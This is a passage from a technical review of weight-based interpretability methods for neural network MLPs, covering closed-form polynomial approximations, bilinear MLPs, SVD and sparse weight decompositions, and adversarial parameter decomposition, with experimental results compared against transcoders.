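The method uses no text or activations, but it works only if every neuron's input stays close to zero, where the expansion is accurate. To ensure this, Morala and colleagues constrain the network during training. They scale its inputs to lie between −1 and 1, use an activation function such as tanh, and force the absolute values of the weights into each hidden neuron to sum to 1. This keeps the input to every hidden neuron between −1 and 1. They acknowledge that these constraints can make training slower and less effective.

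In one test, they generated data from the polynomial $4x_1 - 3x_2x_3$ and trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on it. On average, the two largest coefficients they recovered belonged to the two correct terms. Their other tests used small tables of data, such as house prices. Language models are not trained under such constraints. A Taylor expansion is also not useful for ReLU, which has no derivative at zero and is a straight line on either side.

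### The best linear formula

Belrose and Rigg instead look for the polynomial with the smallest average squared error over a whole distribution of inputs. They assume the input $x$ is Gaussian with a known mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The Gaussian has the greatest entropy of all distributions with that mean and covariance, so choosing it adds the fewest further assumptions about the data.

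For a linear approximation $Bx + a$ of an MLP $f$, this is ordinary least squares, with the solution

$$B = \mathrm{Cov}[f(x), x]\,\Sigma^{-1}, \qquad a = \mathbb{E}[f(x)] - B\mu$$

The difficulty lies in computing the covariance and the mean of $f(x)$ without running the network on samples. Let $y = W_1x + b_1$ be the vector of inputs to the activation function $\phi$, called pre-activations. Since $y$ is a linear function of a Gaussian vector, it is also Gaussian. Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, then gives

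$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi(y_i), x_j\big) = \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, x_j)\;\mathbb{E}[\phi'(y_i)]$$

So the covariance of a neuron's output with an input is the covariance before the nonlinearity, multiplied by the neuron's average slope. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of these average slopes, then $\mathrm{Cov}[f(x), x] = W_2 D W_1 \Sigma$. The $\Sigma$ cancels in the formula for $B$, leaving

$$B = W_2\,D\,W_1$$

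The best linear formula is therefore the original MLP with each neuron's nonlinear function replaced by a fixed multiplier. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so the multiplier is the probability that the neuron is active. If its pre-activation has mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, this probability is $\Phi(m_i/s_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The average outputs needed for $a$ also have explicit formulas for ReLU and for GELU, the smooth variant GPT-2 uses.

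The data enter only through $m_i$ and $s_i$, which depend on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. Paulo and colleagues proposed comparing a skip transcoder's linear part with an analytic approximation of the MLP, and $B$ is the natural candidate for that approximation.

### Quadratics and gated units

A quadratic approximation is still a least-squares problem if the products $x_kx_l$ count as additional inputs. It requires averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[\phi(y_i)\,x_kx_l]$, which involve three correlated variables. Belrose and Rigg reduce these to one variable by splitting each input into a part that $y_i$ predicts and a remainder:

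$$x_k = \alpha_k + \beta_k\,y_i + \varepsilon_k$$

For Gaussian variables, the remainder $\varepsilon_k$ is independent of $y_i$. Multiplying out gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(y_i)x_kx_l] = \beta_k\beta_l\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(y_i)y_i^2] + (\alpha_k\beta_l + \alpha_l\beta_k)\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(y_i)y_i] + \big(\alpha_k\alpha_l + \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_k,\varepsilon_l)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(y_i)]$$

Only averages over the single variable $y_i$ remain, and these have known formulas. The same reduction works for any degree, but the number of coefficients grows so fast that Belrose and Rigg consider degree two the practical limit for large networks.

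The formula above also covers gated MLPs, where each neuron outputs $\phi(y_i)\,z_i$ and $z_i$ is a second linear function of the input. Since $z_i$ is also Gaussian, it can take the place of one of the inputs in the formula. For a mixture of Gaussians, such as one for each class of image, the calculation runs separately for each component. The total covariance is then the average covariance within the components plus the covariance of their means.

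### What a low-degree formula leaves out

A single ReLU neuron shows when these approximations work. Let its output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(z + b)$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable and $b$ is the bias. With $b = 0$, the neuron is active on half of all inputs, and the best approximations are

$$0.40 + 0.50\,z \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.20 + 0.50\,z + 0.20\,z^2$$

The quadratic is very close over the most common range. At $z = 2$ it gives 2.00, correct to two decimal places, and at $z = -2$ almost exactly zero. It gets worse further out, and at $z = -3$ it gives 0.50 although the neuron is off.

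With $b = -2$, the neuron is active only when $z$ exceeds 2, which happens on about 2 percent of inputs. The table gives the share of the neuron's variance that the best polynomial of each degree explains.

| Degree of polynomial | Bias 0, active on 50% of inputs | Bias −2, active on 2.3% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 73.3% | 9.1% |
| 2 (quadratic) | 96.7% | 34.7% |
| 3 (cubic) | 96.7% | 68.8% |
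| 4 (quartic) | 98.6% | 88.0% |

The quadratic for the rarely active neuron describes it poorly. At $z = 3$ the neuron outputs 1, while the quadratic gives 0.29. At $z = -3$ the neuron is off, but the quadratic gives 0.16, more than half its value at $z = 3$. A parabola that is nearly flat over the common inputs can't also rise steeply on only one side.

The score for the whole layer can be good despite this failure. The neuron with bias 0 has about 60 times the variance of the rarely active one. If a layer consisted of these two neurons, each writing to its own output, the quadratic would explain 96 percent of the layer's total variance but miss about two thirds of the rarely active neuron's variance. This matters for interpretability because researchers often hope to find a rare response to one specific thing, and transcoder features are designed to be active rarely.

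A layer can also be simpler than its neurons. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ equals $z$ exactly, even though a linear formula explains only 73 percent of the variance of either neuron. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well a low-degree formula fits a real MLP.

### Handwritten digits

Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which they trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. For the input distribution, they used a mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each digit, with that digit's mean and covariance. People find it hard to tell real MNIST images apart from samples of such a mixture.

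The exact quadratic took too much computation. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and so 307,720 different products of two pixels, and the solution requires a covariance matrix with about 95 billion entries. That matrix is easy to handle only if the inputs are independent standard normal variables, so Belrose and Rigg started with the solution for that case and fine-tuned it on samples from the mixture. They expect the result to be close to the true optimum because every local minimum of the problem is a global one.

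The quadratic explained more than 95 percent of the variance in the network's outputs, even at the end of training. The linear formula did well early on, but its error rose sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about step 4,000. Over the same period, the quadratic's error stayed nearly constant. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network first learns mostly linear structure and then adds largely quadratic structure. They measured these errors on samples from the Gaussian mixture they fitted the formulas to, so the figures don't show how accurate the formulas are on inputs that the mixture describes poorly.

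Belrose and Rigg also tested whether the formula identifies directions that the original network uses. The matrix of linear coefficients has ten outputs, so a singular value decomposition gives ten input directions in order of importance. They removed these directions from every test image and ran the original ReLU network on the edited images. Removing four directions brought its accuracy below 50 percent. Removing all ten, out of 784 input dimensions, left it close to random guessing, although people could still read the digits. This is better evidence that the network uses these directions than a low approximation error would be, because the test was on the network itself. But they did not test the effect of removing the directions used by a linear classifier trained directly on the images, which might have reduced accuracy about as much.

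### MLPs in language models

Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work. No later work appears to directly compare a closed-form polynomial with a transcoder in a language model. The nearest comparison, by Shabalin and Piotrowski, tested an MLP's own neurons rather than a formula. Several researchers have fitted linear maps and polynomials to the recorded inputs and outputs of language-model MLPs. These maps are computed from calibration data rather than the weights, but they indicate how well a weight-derived formula could do.

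In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) computed the best linear map for every MLP in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and llama-160M, which each have 12 layers. Belrose and Rigg solve the same least-squares problem, but they assume Gaussian inputs where Whipp uses recorded activations. Apart from sampling error, no linear formula can explain more variance on the same inputs, however it was obtained.

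The results varied widely within each model. In GPT-2 Small, the linear map explained 99.6 percent of the variance in the third layer but only 22 percent in the ninth. In llama-160M, which has gated MLPs, the range was 37 to 98 percent. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same width, depth and activation function, but the layers that are close to linear differ between the two models. The pattern within each model hardly changed when Whipp used a novel or a book of mathematical puzzles instead of Wikipedia. In the two layers tested in a larger model, TinyLlama-1.1B, the linear map explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variance.

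A high share of explained variance can also be misleading. In the third layer of GPT-2 Small, the linear map explained 99.6 percent of the variance overall but only 16 percent for the median output entry. Almost all the variance lay along one direction, in which the output is linear in the input. Whipp then put the linear maps into the models and measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. In the first layer of llama-160M, the map explained 96 percent of the variance but raised perplexity by 76, from about 41. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the map explained only 79 percent but raised perplexity by just 2.6, from about 64.

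In these experiments, computing the linear map in closed form avoided the slow convergence of gradient descent. In the second layer of GPT-2 Small, the exact linear solution explained 95 percent of the variance. A linear map trained by gradient descent on the same data explained only about 25 percent after 3,000 steps and took about 50,000 steps to converge, because a few directions in the data have far more variance than the rest. Someone who tested only the trained map at 3,000 steps would have concluded that the layer was strongly nonlinear.

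In larger models, a linear map can also replace some MLPs with little increase in perplexity. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced one MLP at a time with a linear map fitted to 10,000 tokens. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any one MLP raised perplexity by at most 3.7 percent. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase ranged from 1.9 percent for the eleventh layer to 513 percent for the first.

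The Pythia-160M results allow a rough comparison with trained replacements. Balogh's least damaging linear replacement in that model raised perplexity by 8.6 percent, or the loss by about 0.08. In the same model, Paulo and colleagues' skip transcoders raised the loss by 0.6 to 0.7 percent, or about 0.02 if the model's loss is around 3. The two experiments used different texts and may have used different layers, but the gap suggests that the skip transcoder's nonlinear part is useful.

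Polynomials have not yet closed this gap. Whipp added 16 products, each of two linear functions of the input, to the best linear map. The median gain in explained variance was less than one percentage point, and the largest was 13 points. Predictions sometimes improved much more. In the first layer of llama-160M, the products raised explained variance by only 0.2 points but reduced the increase in perplexity from replacing the MLP from 76 to 43. Sixteen products are very few compared with the thousands of neurons in these MLPs, so a full quadratic might do considerably better.

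In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to what the best linear map leaves unexplained in GPT-2 Small, using the 10 percent of tokens where this remainder was largest. The polynomials explained at most 6 percent of the remainder in layer 9 and 26 percent in layer 11. He attributes the failure to switch-like neurons. One neuron in layer 11 was active on 11 percent of all tokens, but on 81 percent of the most nonlinear tokens and only 0.4 percent of the most nearly linear ones. This agrees with the one-neuron example, in which low-degree polynomials fail when a neuron is usually off.

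The evidence against higher degrees is weaker than it looks. A complete cubic in the 50 input directions that Balogh kept has 23,426 terms, about three times the number of tokens available for fitting, and he found signs of overfitting. He also chose the 50 directions by variance, which can discard important information. In an extreme case, *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) kept the eight directions with 95 percent of the variance in GPT-2's activations, and perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441.

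Nearly all these experiments replace one layer at a time. *Variance Is Not Importance* also tested replacing whole transformer layers, including attention, with linear maps in Mistral 7B. Replacing the last layer raised perplexity by 1.7, while replacing five layers in sequence raised it by 151. Each replacement changes the inputs to later layers, so maps fitted to the original inputs become less accurate. Formulas based on the mean and covariance of the original inputs would lose accuracy for the same reason.

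### MLPs that are already quadratic

Approximation error disappears if the MLP is a polynomial to begin with. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study gated MLPs without the nonlinear function in the gate:

$$f(x) = P\,\big[(Wx) \odot (Vx)\big]$$

Every output is then exactly quadratic in the input. For any output direction $u$, such as the direction that raises the score for the digit 5, there is a symmetric matrix $Q$ with

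$$u \cdot f(x) = x^\top Q\,x, \qquad Q = \sum_a (P^\top u)_a\;\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w_a v_a^\top + v_a w_a^\top\big)$$

where $w_a$ and $v_a$ are row $a$ of $W$ and of $V$. Entry $Q_{kl}$ gives the strength with which inputs $k$ and $l$ act together on this output. Every symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so

$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i \cdot x)^2$$

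This replaces a large table of interactions with a list of separate terms that a researcher can sort by the size of their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few directions account for most of the output.

The simplest interaction is a product of two inputs, which works like a logical AND when both are 0 or 1:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

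If only one input is present, the two terms cancel. If both are present, the second term is zero and the output is 1. An AND therefore appears in the eigendecomposition as one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size.

On MNIST, the leading eigenvectors look like strokes or whole digits. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions. Pearce and colleagues found that the top eigenvectors from separate training runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and Rigg kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1 percent of accuracy.

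The method can also reveal faults in a network. In models trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors had large weights on pixels at the edge of the image, where digits seldom appear. Pearce and colleagues used this to construct by hand a pattern that made the model misclassify images. This required only the weights, because the ten digit outputs provide the directions $u$. But the result depends on how the network was trained, and the clearest eigenvectors came from models trained with random noise added to the images.

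The same eigendecomposition applies to the quadratic approximations that Belrose and Rigg compute for ordinary MLPs. They suggest that the eigenvectors for all the output directions of a transformer MLP could serve as a large set of readable directions, somewhat like SAE features, but did not test this.

### Bilinear language models

An MLP in the middle of a language model has no outputs with obvious meanings, so Pearce and colleagues obtained the directions $u$ by training SAEs on the MLP's output, using about 150 million tokens. The interactions come from the weights alone, but the features they connect come from a trained replacement network.

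For example, in a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, one SAE feature promotes positive words such as "good" after negations such as "not". Its strongest interactions pair features for negation with features that promote negative words, and neither kind has much effect alone. Two eigenvalues of its matrix $Q$ stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, which is close to the pattern for AND. An approximation from their eigenvectors correlated at 0.76 with the feature's true value on inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they selected this circuit because it was a good example.

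They also tested many features in this model and in two others, with 162 and 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's value. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. These results cover large activations better than small ones and exclude inputs where the feature should be off.

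The result also depends on the SAE. In one layer of the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs for different lengths of time. Between the shortest and longest training runs, the average correlation using two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the normalised reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The same MLP can therefore look much simpler with one SAE than with another, even when the two SAEs have similar errors.

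Eigenvectors must be perpendicular, but a model's concepts need not be. Each term depends on the square of $q_i \cdot x$, so an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and to its exact opposite, and it may combine two unrelated patterns. Stacked layers are harder to analyze because the formula's degree doubles with every bilinear layer. *Weight-based Decomposition* describes a way to trace eigenvectors back through several layers, but their number grows exponentially with depth. Pearce and colleagues consider the method unlikely to be useful by itself for realistic models with attention.

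### Choosing the architecture in advance

The main drawback of bilinear MLPs is that a developer has to build the model with them. Most strong open models use SwiGLU, a gated MLP with a smooth nonlinear function in the gate. Pearce and colleagues compared the two in a six-layer model with about 30 million parameters. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear MLPs and 1.321 with SwiGLU. The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6 percent fewer passes. With equal training time, the losses were almost the same (1.337 and 1.336) because the bilinear model runs faster.

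Later work has made the attention layers polynomials as well. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes such transformers and cites several earlier experiments in which bilinear transformers performed about as well as standard ones. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantial works that use tensors (multidimensional arrays such as the one that collects all the matrices $Q$) for interpretability, including the work on bilinear MLPs.

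Developers can also convert an existing model that uses SwiGLU. The nonlinear function in SwiGLU is $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, which becomes the linear function $x/2$ when $\beta$ is zero, making the MLP exactly quadratic. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B on 400 million tokens and gradually lowered $\beta$ to zero over the first 120 million. The final loss was only about 0.05 higher than after the same fine-tuning with $\beta$ unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and they compared only the losses, so an explanation of the converted model may not hold for the original TinyLlama.

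## Can weight matrices be split into readable parts?

A polynomial replaces an MLP's nonlinear function. Another approach keeps that function and rewrites only the weight matrices before and after it, which contain nearly all of the layer's parameters. This approach also works for the weight matrices in attention layers.

The usual way to split a matrix is into a sum of rank-one matrices, each built from two vectors:

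$$W \approx \sum_i r_i\,w_i^\top, \qquad hW \approx \sum_i (h \cdot r_i)\,w_i^\top$$

Here $h$ is the vector that enters the matrix. Part $i$ takes the dot product of $h$ with its read vector $r_i$, multiplies its write vector $w_i$ by the result, and adds this to the output. A transcoder feature also reads from one direction and writes to another, but unlike these parts, it has a threshold that keeps it off on most inputs. Every matrix has infinitely many such decompositions, so the methods differ mainly in how they choose one.

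### Singular value decomposition

In singular value decomposition (SVD), the read vectors are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the write vectors. Standard software computes the decomposition from the weights alone.

An SVD reproduces a matrix exactly, but because its vectors rarely contain zeros, it can take more numbers to write down than the matrix itself. The MLP output matrix in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, or 2.4 million entries. Its SVD has 768 parts, each with an input vector of 3,072 numbers and an output vector of 768, for a total of 2.9 million numbers.

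The perpendicular directions can also mix unrelated things. Suppose four neurons respond to "Monday", "Tuesday", "March" and "April", and the three outputs raise the scores of "day", "time" and "month":

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Up to scaling, the SVD is

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\\1\\1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1 & 2 & 1\end{bmatrix} + \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\\-1\\-1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1 & 0 & -1\end{bmatrix}$$

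One part responds to all four words and the other to weekdays minus months. When only the "Monday" neuron is active, the parts contribute $(\tfrac12, 1, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, 0, -\tfrac12)$. Their effects on "month" cancel, so neither part alone shows what the matrix does with "Monday". A more natural decomposition has one part for weekdays and one for months:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix}1\\1\\0\\0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1 & 1 & 0\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}0\\0\\1\\1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0 & 1 & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

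This is also exact, and it has 8 nonzero entries instead of 13. SVD can't find it because the two write vectors overlap at "time" and so are not perpendicular.

Xue and Andrzejak (2026) nevertheless use SVD to explain single predictions. Their method, NaNA, as Yan and colleagues describe it, scores each part of an MLP matrix by how strongly the input activates it and how much its output supports a chosen next token. A few top-scoring parts were enough to recover the model's prediction. The parts come from the weights alone, but the scores require a prompt and a target token. Because the scores favour parts that push towards the target, recovering that token is weaker evidence than reproducing the model's probabilities for all tokens would be.

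### Sparse factors

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) approximates $W$ by the product $AB$ of two sparse matrices. The columns of $A$ are its read vectors and the rows of $B$ its write vectors. When Yan and colleagues minimise the error in the matrix's output, they limit the total number of nonzero entries to $K$:

$$ \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le K$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts nonzero entries. A sparsity of 0.5 means that $A$ and $B$ together have half as many nonzero entries as $W$.

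Finding the best solution is computationally intractable, so SWD uses an approximate method that Boža and Macko (2025) developed for compressing models. The method alternates between the two factors, holding one fixed while it improves the other. Each step is an ordinary least-squares problem except for the limit on nonzero entries.

The weekday example takes one round. We start with two poor write vectors, $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$. The row of $W$ for "Monday" is $(1, 1, 0)$, and the closest combination of the two write vectors uses one of the first and none of the second. The same calculation for the other rows gives the read vectors $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. We then hold the read vectors fixed and solve for the write vectors. Each write vector is the average of the rows that its part has to reproduce. The new write vectors are therefore $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, and the two parts together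 reproduce $W$ exactly.

In a real matrix, least squares makes almost every entry nonzero. The solver therefore keeps only the largest entries, pulls the least-squares solution towards this truncated version, and repeats. For GPT-2, it makes 40 passes over the two factors. It then fixes the positions of the nonzero entries and refits the values in one factor.

Calibration data matters when the limit is too tight to keep everything. Suppose the example allows only four nonzero entries, enough for one of the two parts. In the zero-data variant, the two parts rank equally because they contribute equally to $W$. But suppose a weekday neuron has an activation of 1 on 20 percent of tokens and a month neuron on 2 percent. Leaving out the weekday part then gives an average squared error of $0.20 \times 2 = 0.4$, and leaving out the month part gives $0.04$. The calibrated version uses this information,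 which comes from the input Gram matrix $G$, and keeps the weekday part. The result fits typical text better, but behaviours that are rare in the calibration sample are dropped first.

With the settings that Yan and colleagues used for the GPT-2 output matrix, each unit at a sparsity of 0.5 reads on average from 1,344 neurons and writes to 192 residual-stream entries. At 0.75, a unit still reads from 576 neurons. This is far fewer than in an SVD, but too many for a person to understand the unit by going through its connections.

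### Replacing one matrix

Yan and colleagues compared SWD with transcoders by replacing the output matrix of one MLP in each of five models. The table shows the versions they used for circuits, which were the narrower of each model's two transcoders and SWD at a sparsity of 0.5.

| Model | SWD: calibration tokens | SWD: CE delta | Transcoder: training tokens | Transcoder: CE delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
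| GPT-2 Small | 16,384 | 0.0009 | 2.0 million | 0.0005 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,024 | 0.0012 | 25.2 million | 0.0017 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,024 | 0.0007 | 33.6 million | −0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 0.0007 | 25.2 million | 0.0015 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 | −0.0004 | 134.2 million | 0.0004 |

SWD used less than 1 percent as many tokens in every case. The KL divergence and the error in the matrix's own output ranked the methods in the same order in GPT-2 and the Qwen2.5 models.

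However, the test favours SWD. A transcoder normally replaces a whole MLP, including the nonlinearity. Here it was used to approximate a single matrix, which is a linear map, with features that have thresholds, whereas SWD uses another linear map. SWD also puts no limit on how many units are active at once, while the transcoder's training penalised active features. Nor is the test a demanding one for fidelity, because it replaces only one matrix out of dozens or hundreds. All the CE deltas are tiny, and two are negative, meaning that the altered model predicted the test text slightly better than the original.

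Yan and colleagues then used the replacements to build circuits for up to four tasks. One was the year task that Dunefsky and colleagues also used, in which the model completes a range such as "1737 to 17". Another was indirect-object identification (IOI), in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other two involve Python documentation and gendered pronouns. They scored each unit by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the task score with respect to that activation, then averaging the positive values over training examples. They kept the highest-scoring units and counted how many they needed to reach a given level of sufficiency or necessity.

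In GPT-2, SWD needed fewer units than transcoders and far fewer edges, which are the nonzero entries in the read and write vectors. On the year task, a circuit that fully preserved the task score with the other units set to zero had 12,303 edges with SWD at a sparsity of 0.75 and 184,320 with the narrower transcoder. Each transcoder feature here has 3,840 edges, so the transcoder circuit contained 48 features. An SWD unit averages about 768 edges, so the SWD circuit contained about 16 units. The SWD circuit therefore had about one fifteenth as many edges because it had about a third as many units and each unit had about a fifth as many edges on average. The sparsity setting fixed the difference in edges per unit in advance.

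The circuits are also partial, because the researchers remove units from only one matrix and leave the rest of the network unchanged, including every attention head and every other MLP. A few units may therefore be enough mainly because the task depends little on that matrix.

To see whether sparsity itself matters, Yan and colleagues ran the same test on two exact but dense factorisations of the GPT-2 matrix: its SVD and one built from random directions. Both needed more edges than SWD, as expected from their dense vectors. SWD usually needed fewer units too, but both dense factorisations were competitive on IOI. Since even random directions can give a small circuit on this task, a small number of units doesn't show that the units are meaningful.

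### Replacing a whole MLP

A fairer comparison with transcoders replaces the entire MLP. SWD factorises both matrices and keeps GPT-2's nonlinear function, GELU, between them:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x\,A_1B_1 + b_1)\,A_2B_2 + b_2$$

In the same layer of GPT-2 Small, SWD at a sparsity of 0.5 had a CE delta of 0.0040 using 16,384 tokens. A transcoder with 24,576 features had a CE delta of 0.0035 using 6.29 million tokens. SWD at a sparsity of 0.75 was considerably worse, at 0.0205. SWD still needed far less data, but the circuit results were mixed. SWD often needed fewer edges than the transcoder to reach the same necessity drop, but the transcoder did about as well in several comparisons of sufficiency and number of units.

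Keeping the nonlinearity helps fidelity because SWD doesn't have to approximate GELU, but it leaves the hardest part of the MLP unexplained. A transcoder feature runs from the MLP's input to its output, whereas an SWD unit stops at the 3,072 neurons on one side of GELU. The unit's effect on the other side depends on which other units are active, so SWD has the same problem as SAEs when researchers trace a circuit through an MLP.

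Yan and colleagues measured this dependence for pairs of units in the first matrix. If $c_i$ and $c_j$ are two units' contributions to the total input $u$ of the neurons, the interaction is

$$\mathrm{GELU}(u) - \mathrm{GELU}(u - c_i) - \mathrm{GELU}(u - c_j) + \mathrm{GELU}(u - c_i - c_j)$$

The interaction between two units would be zero if their effects added up. Among 128 of the most influential units, it was on average 9 percent as large as the units' separate effects, and 22 percent for the strongest pair. These values are moderate, but each unit has many partners, and pairwise figures don't measure what happens when dozens of units act together. The effects of units in the second matrix, after GELU, do add up exactly.

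### Replacing the whole model

Small errors can build up when many matrices change at once. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with factors that had about 32 percent as many nonzero entries, which gave a loss of 3.90 (perplexity 49). They then fine-tuned the nonzero values on 16.4 million tokens, leaving the zeros in place, and the loss fell to 3.44 (perplexity 31). They plot the unmodified model's loss on the same text but do not give the number.

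The fine-tuning minimised the error in predicting the next token rather than the difference from GPT-2's own predictions, so the lower loss does not measure faithfulness to GPT-2. The fine-tuning and test text both came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages assembled years after GPT-2, so some of the improvement may come from adapting to this kind of text. Fine-tuning by gradient descent also makes the result less clearly weight-derived, although the connections still come from the factorisation.

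For comparison, the researchers trained a model of the same size with sparse weights from the start, a method Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025. With almost the same number of nonzero weights, it reached a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. SWD used less than 1 percent as many tokens, not counting those OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

The circuits from the two models were similar in size on the year and pronoun tasks. On IOI and the documentation task, removing the sparse model's circuit barely lowered that model's score, or even raised it, while SWD's circuits passed this test. But the researchers could select only MLP units in the sparse model, and IOI relies heavily on attention heads.

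### Factors without data

The zero-data factors matched the GPT-2 matrix more closely than the calibrated factors at all seven sparsity levels tested, from 0.125 to 0.875. The calibrated factors gave better model predictions at high sparsity, when few nonzero entries are allowed, as in the weekday example.

Circuits built from the zero-data factors were still usable. At a sparsity of 0.375, three units gave a sufficiency of 0.96 on the documentation task, and 256 units gave 0.99 on the year task. Results were weakest on the pronoun task. Only the factorisation needed no data, as ranking the units and setting their average values still required task examples (80,000 for the year task).

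Yan and colleagues suggest applying the variant at every step of a model's training to follow how circuits develop, but they have not tried this. It might be difficult because a sparse factorisation is not unique. Its units can depend on the objective, the starting point and the sparsity level, so a change in the units from one training step to the next might come from the solver rather than the model.

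### Do the units have meanings?

SWD's objective rewards accuracy and zeros but does not favour units with a single meaning. Yan and colleagues checked six high-ranking units from a circuit for the year task. For each unit, they collected the 20 passages from a 2,048-token sample that activated it most strongly and had GPT-5.5 summarise the pattern. Four units seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, one to punctuation and one to species names.

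This is weak evidence because it covers only six of 9,208 units, and the researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen units. The sample was also short, and most of the passages they quote are about lobsters, with many measurements and dates ("a carapace length of 15 mm"). Units with no special role in the year task might get similar labels on such text.

Another experiment tested whether a unit helps with editing. The researchers changed the original output matrix along one unit's read vector to make "down" more likely than "left" after "The opposite of up is". This edit had fewer side effects on unrelated prompts than an edit based on a random unit or a small fine-tuned update of similar strength. An edit based on the activation vector for that prompt did even better, and it requires no decomposition.

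### Training a decomposition

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a method from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses a different criterion for a good part. It looks for parts of the weights that are needed on few prompts and can be removed on the rest without changing the output. In an example from Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a model's weights may encode that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt where this fact is irrelevant, removing the part that encodes it should not change the output.

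VPD is the third in a series of such methods. In the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, each part could span all the weights of the model, so storing one part took as much memory as the model itself. Stochastic parameter decomposition reduced the memory needed by making each part a single rank-one matrix, but researchers had not applied it to a whole language model. VPD keeps the rank-one parts and tests more strictly which ones the model needs.

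Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix as

$$W = \sum_c r_c\,w_c^\top + \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the parts leave out. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A separate network, the selector, looks at the model's activations and gives every part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each token. The test then multiplies each part by some number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1:

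$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,r_c\,w_c^\top + m_\Delta\,\Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \qquad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 has to stay, while keeping, removing or shrinking a part with an importance of 0 should not change the model's output. Training minimises the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs, both for random multipliers and for multipliers that gradient ascent picks to make the divergence as large as possible. Further penalties keep the importances low, discourage parts that are needed often, and keep $\Delta$ small.

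Allowing every combination is much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts together. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so under a simpler test both would count as unimportant. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so VPD must count both as important. The strict test also rules out a lookup table in which every training text has its own part. Such a table could reproduce every output if one part were active at a time, but it would fail once the other parts were restored.

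VPD falls between weight-derived and trained replacements. Any combination of its parts is a set of weights that the original architecture can run, but VPD finds those parts by gradient descent on text. The selector is also a large network. In the main experiment, it was a transformer with a residual stream of 2,048 entries, compared with 768 in the model under study. It processes the whole text at once, so its choice for one token can depend on later tokens that the language model doesn't have access to at that point.

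### How well VPD reproduces a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, splitting its 24 attention and MLP matrices into parts. About 10,000 of these parts were ever important, and an average of 205 were important for any one token. The table shows the model's loss with different choices of multipliers, all without $\Delta$. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

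| Parts kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random multipliers in the permitted range | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

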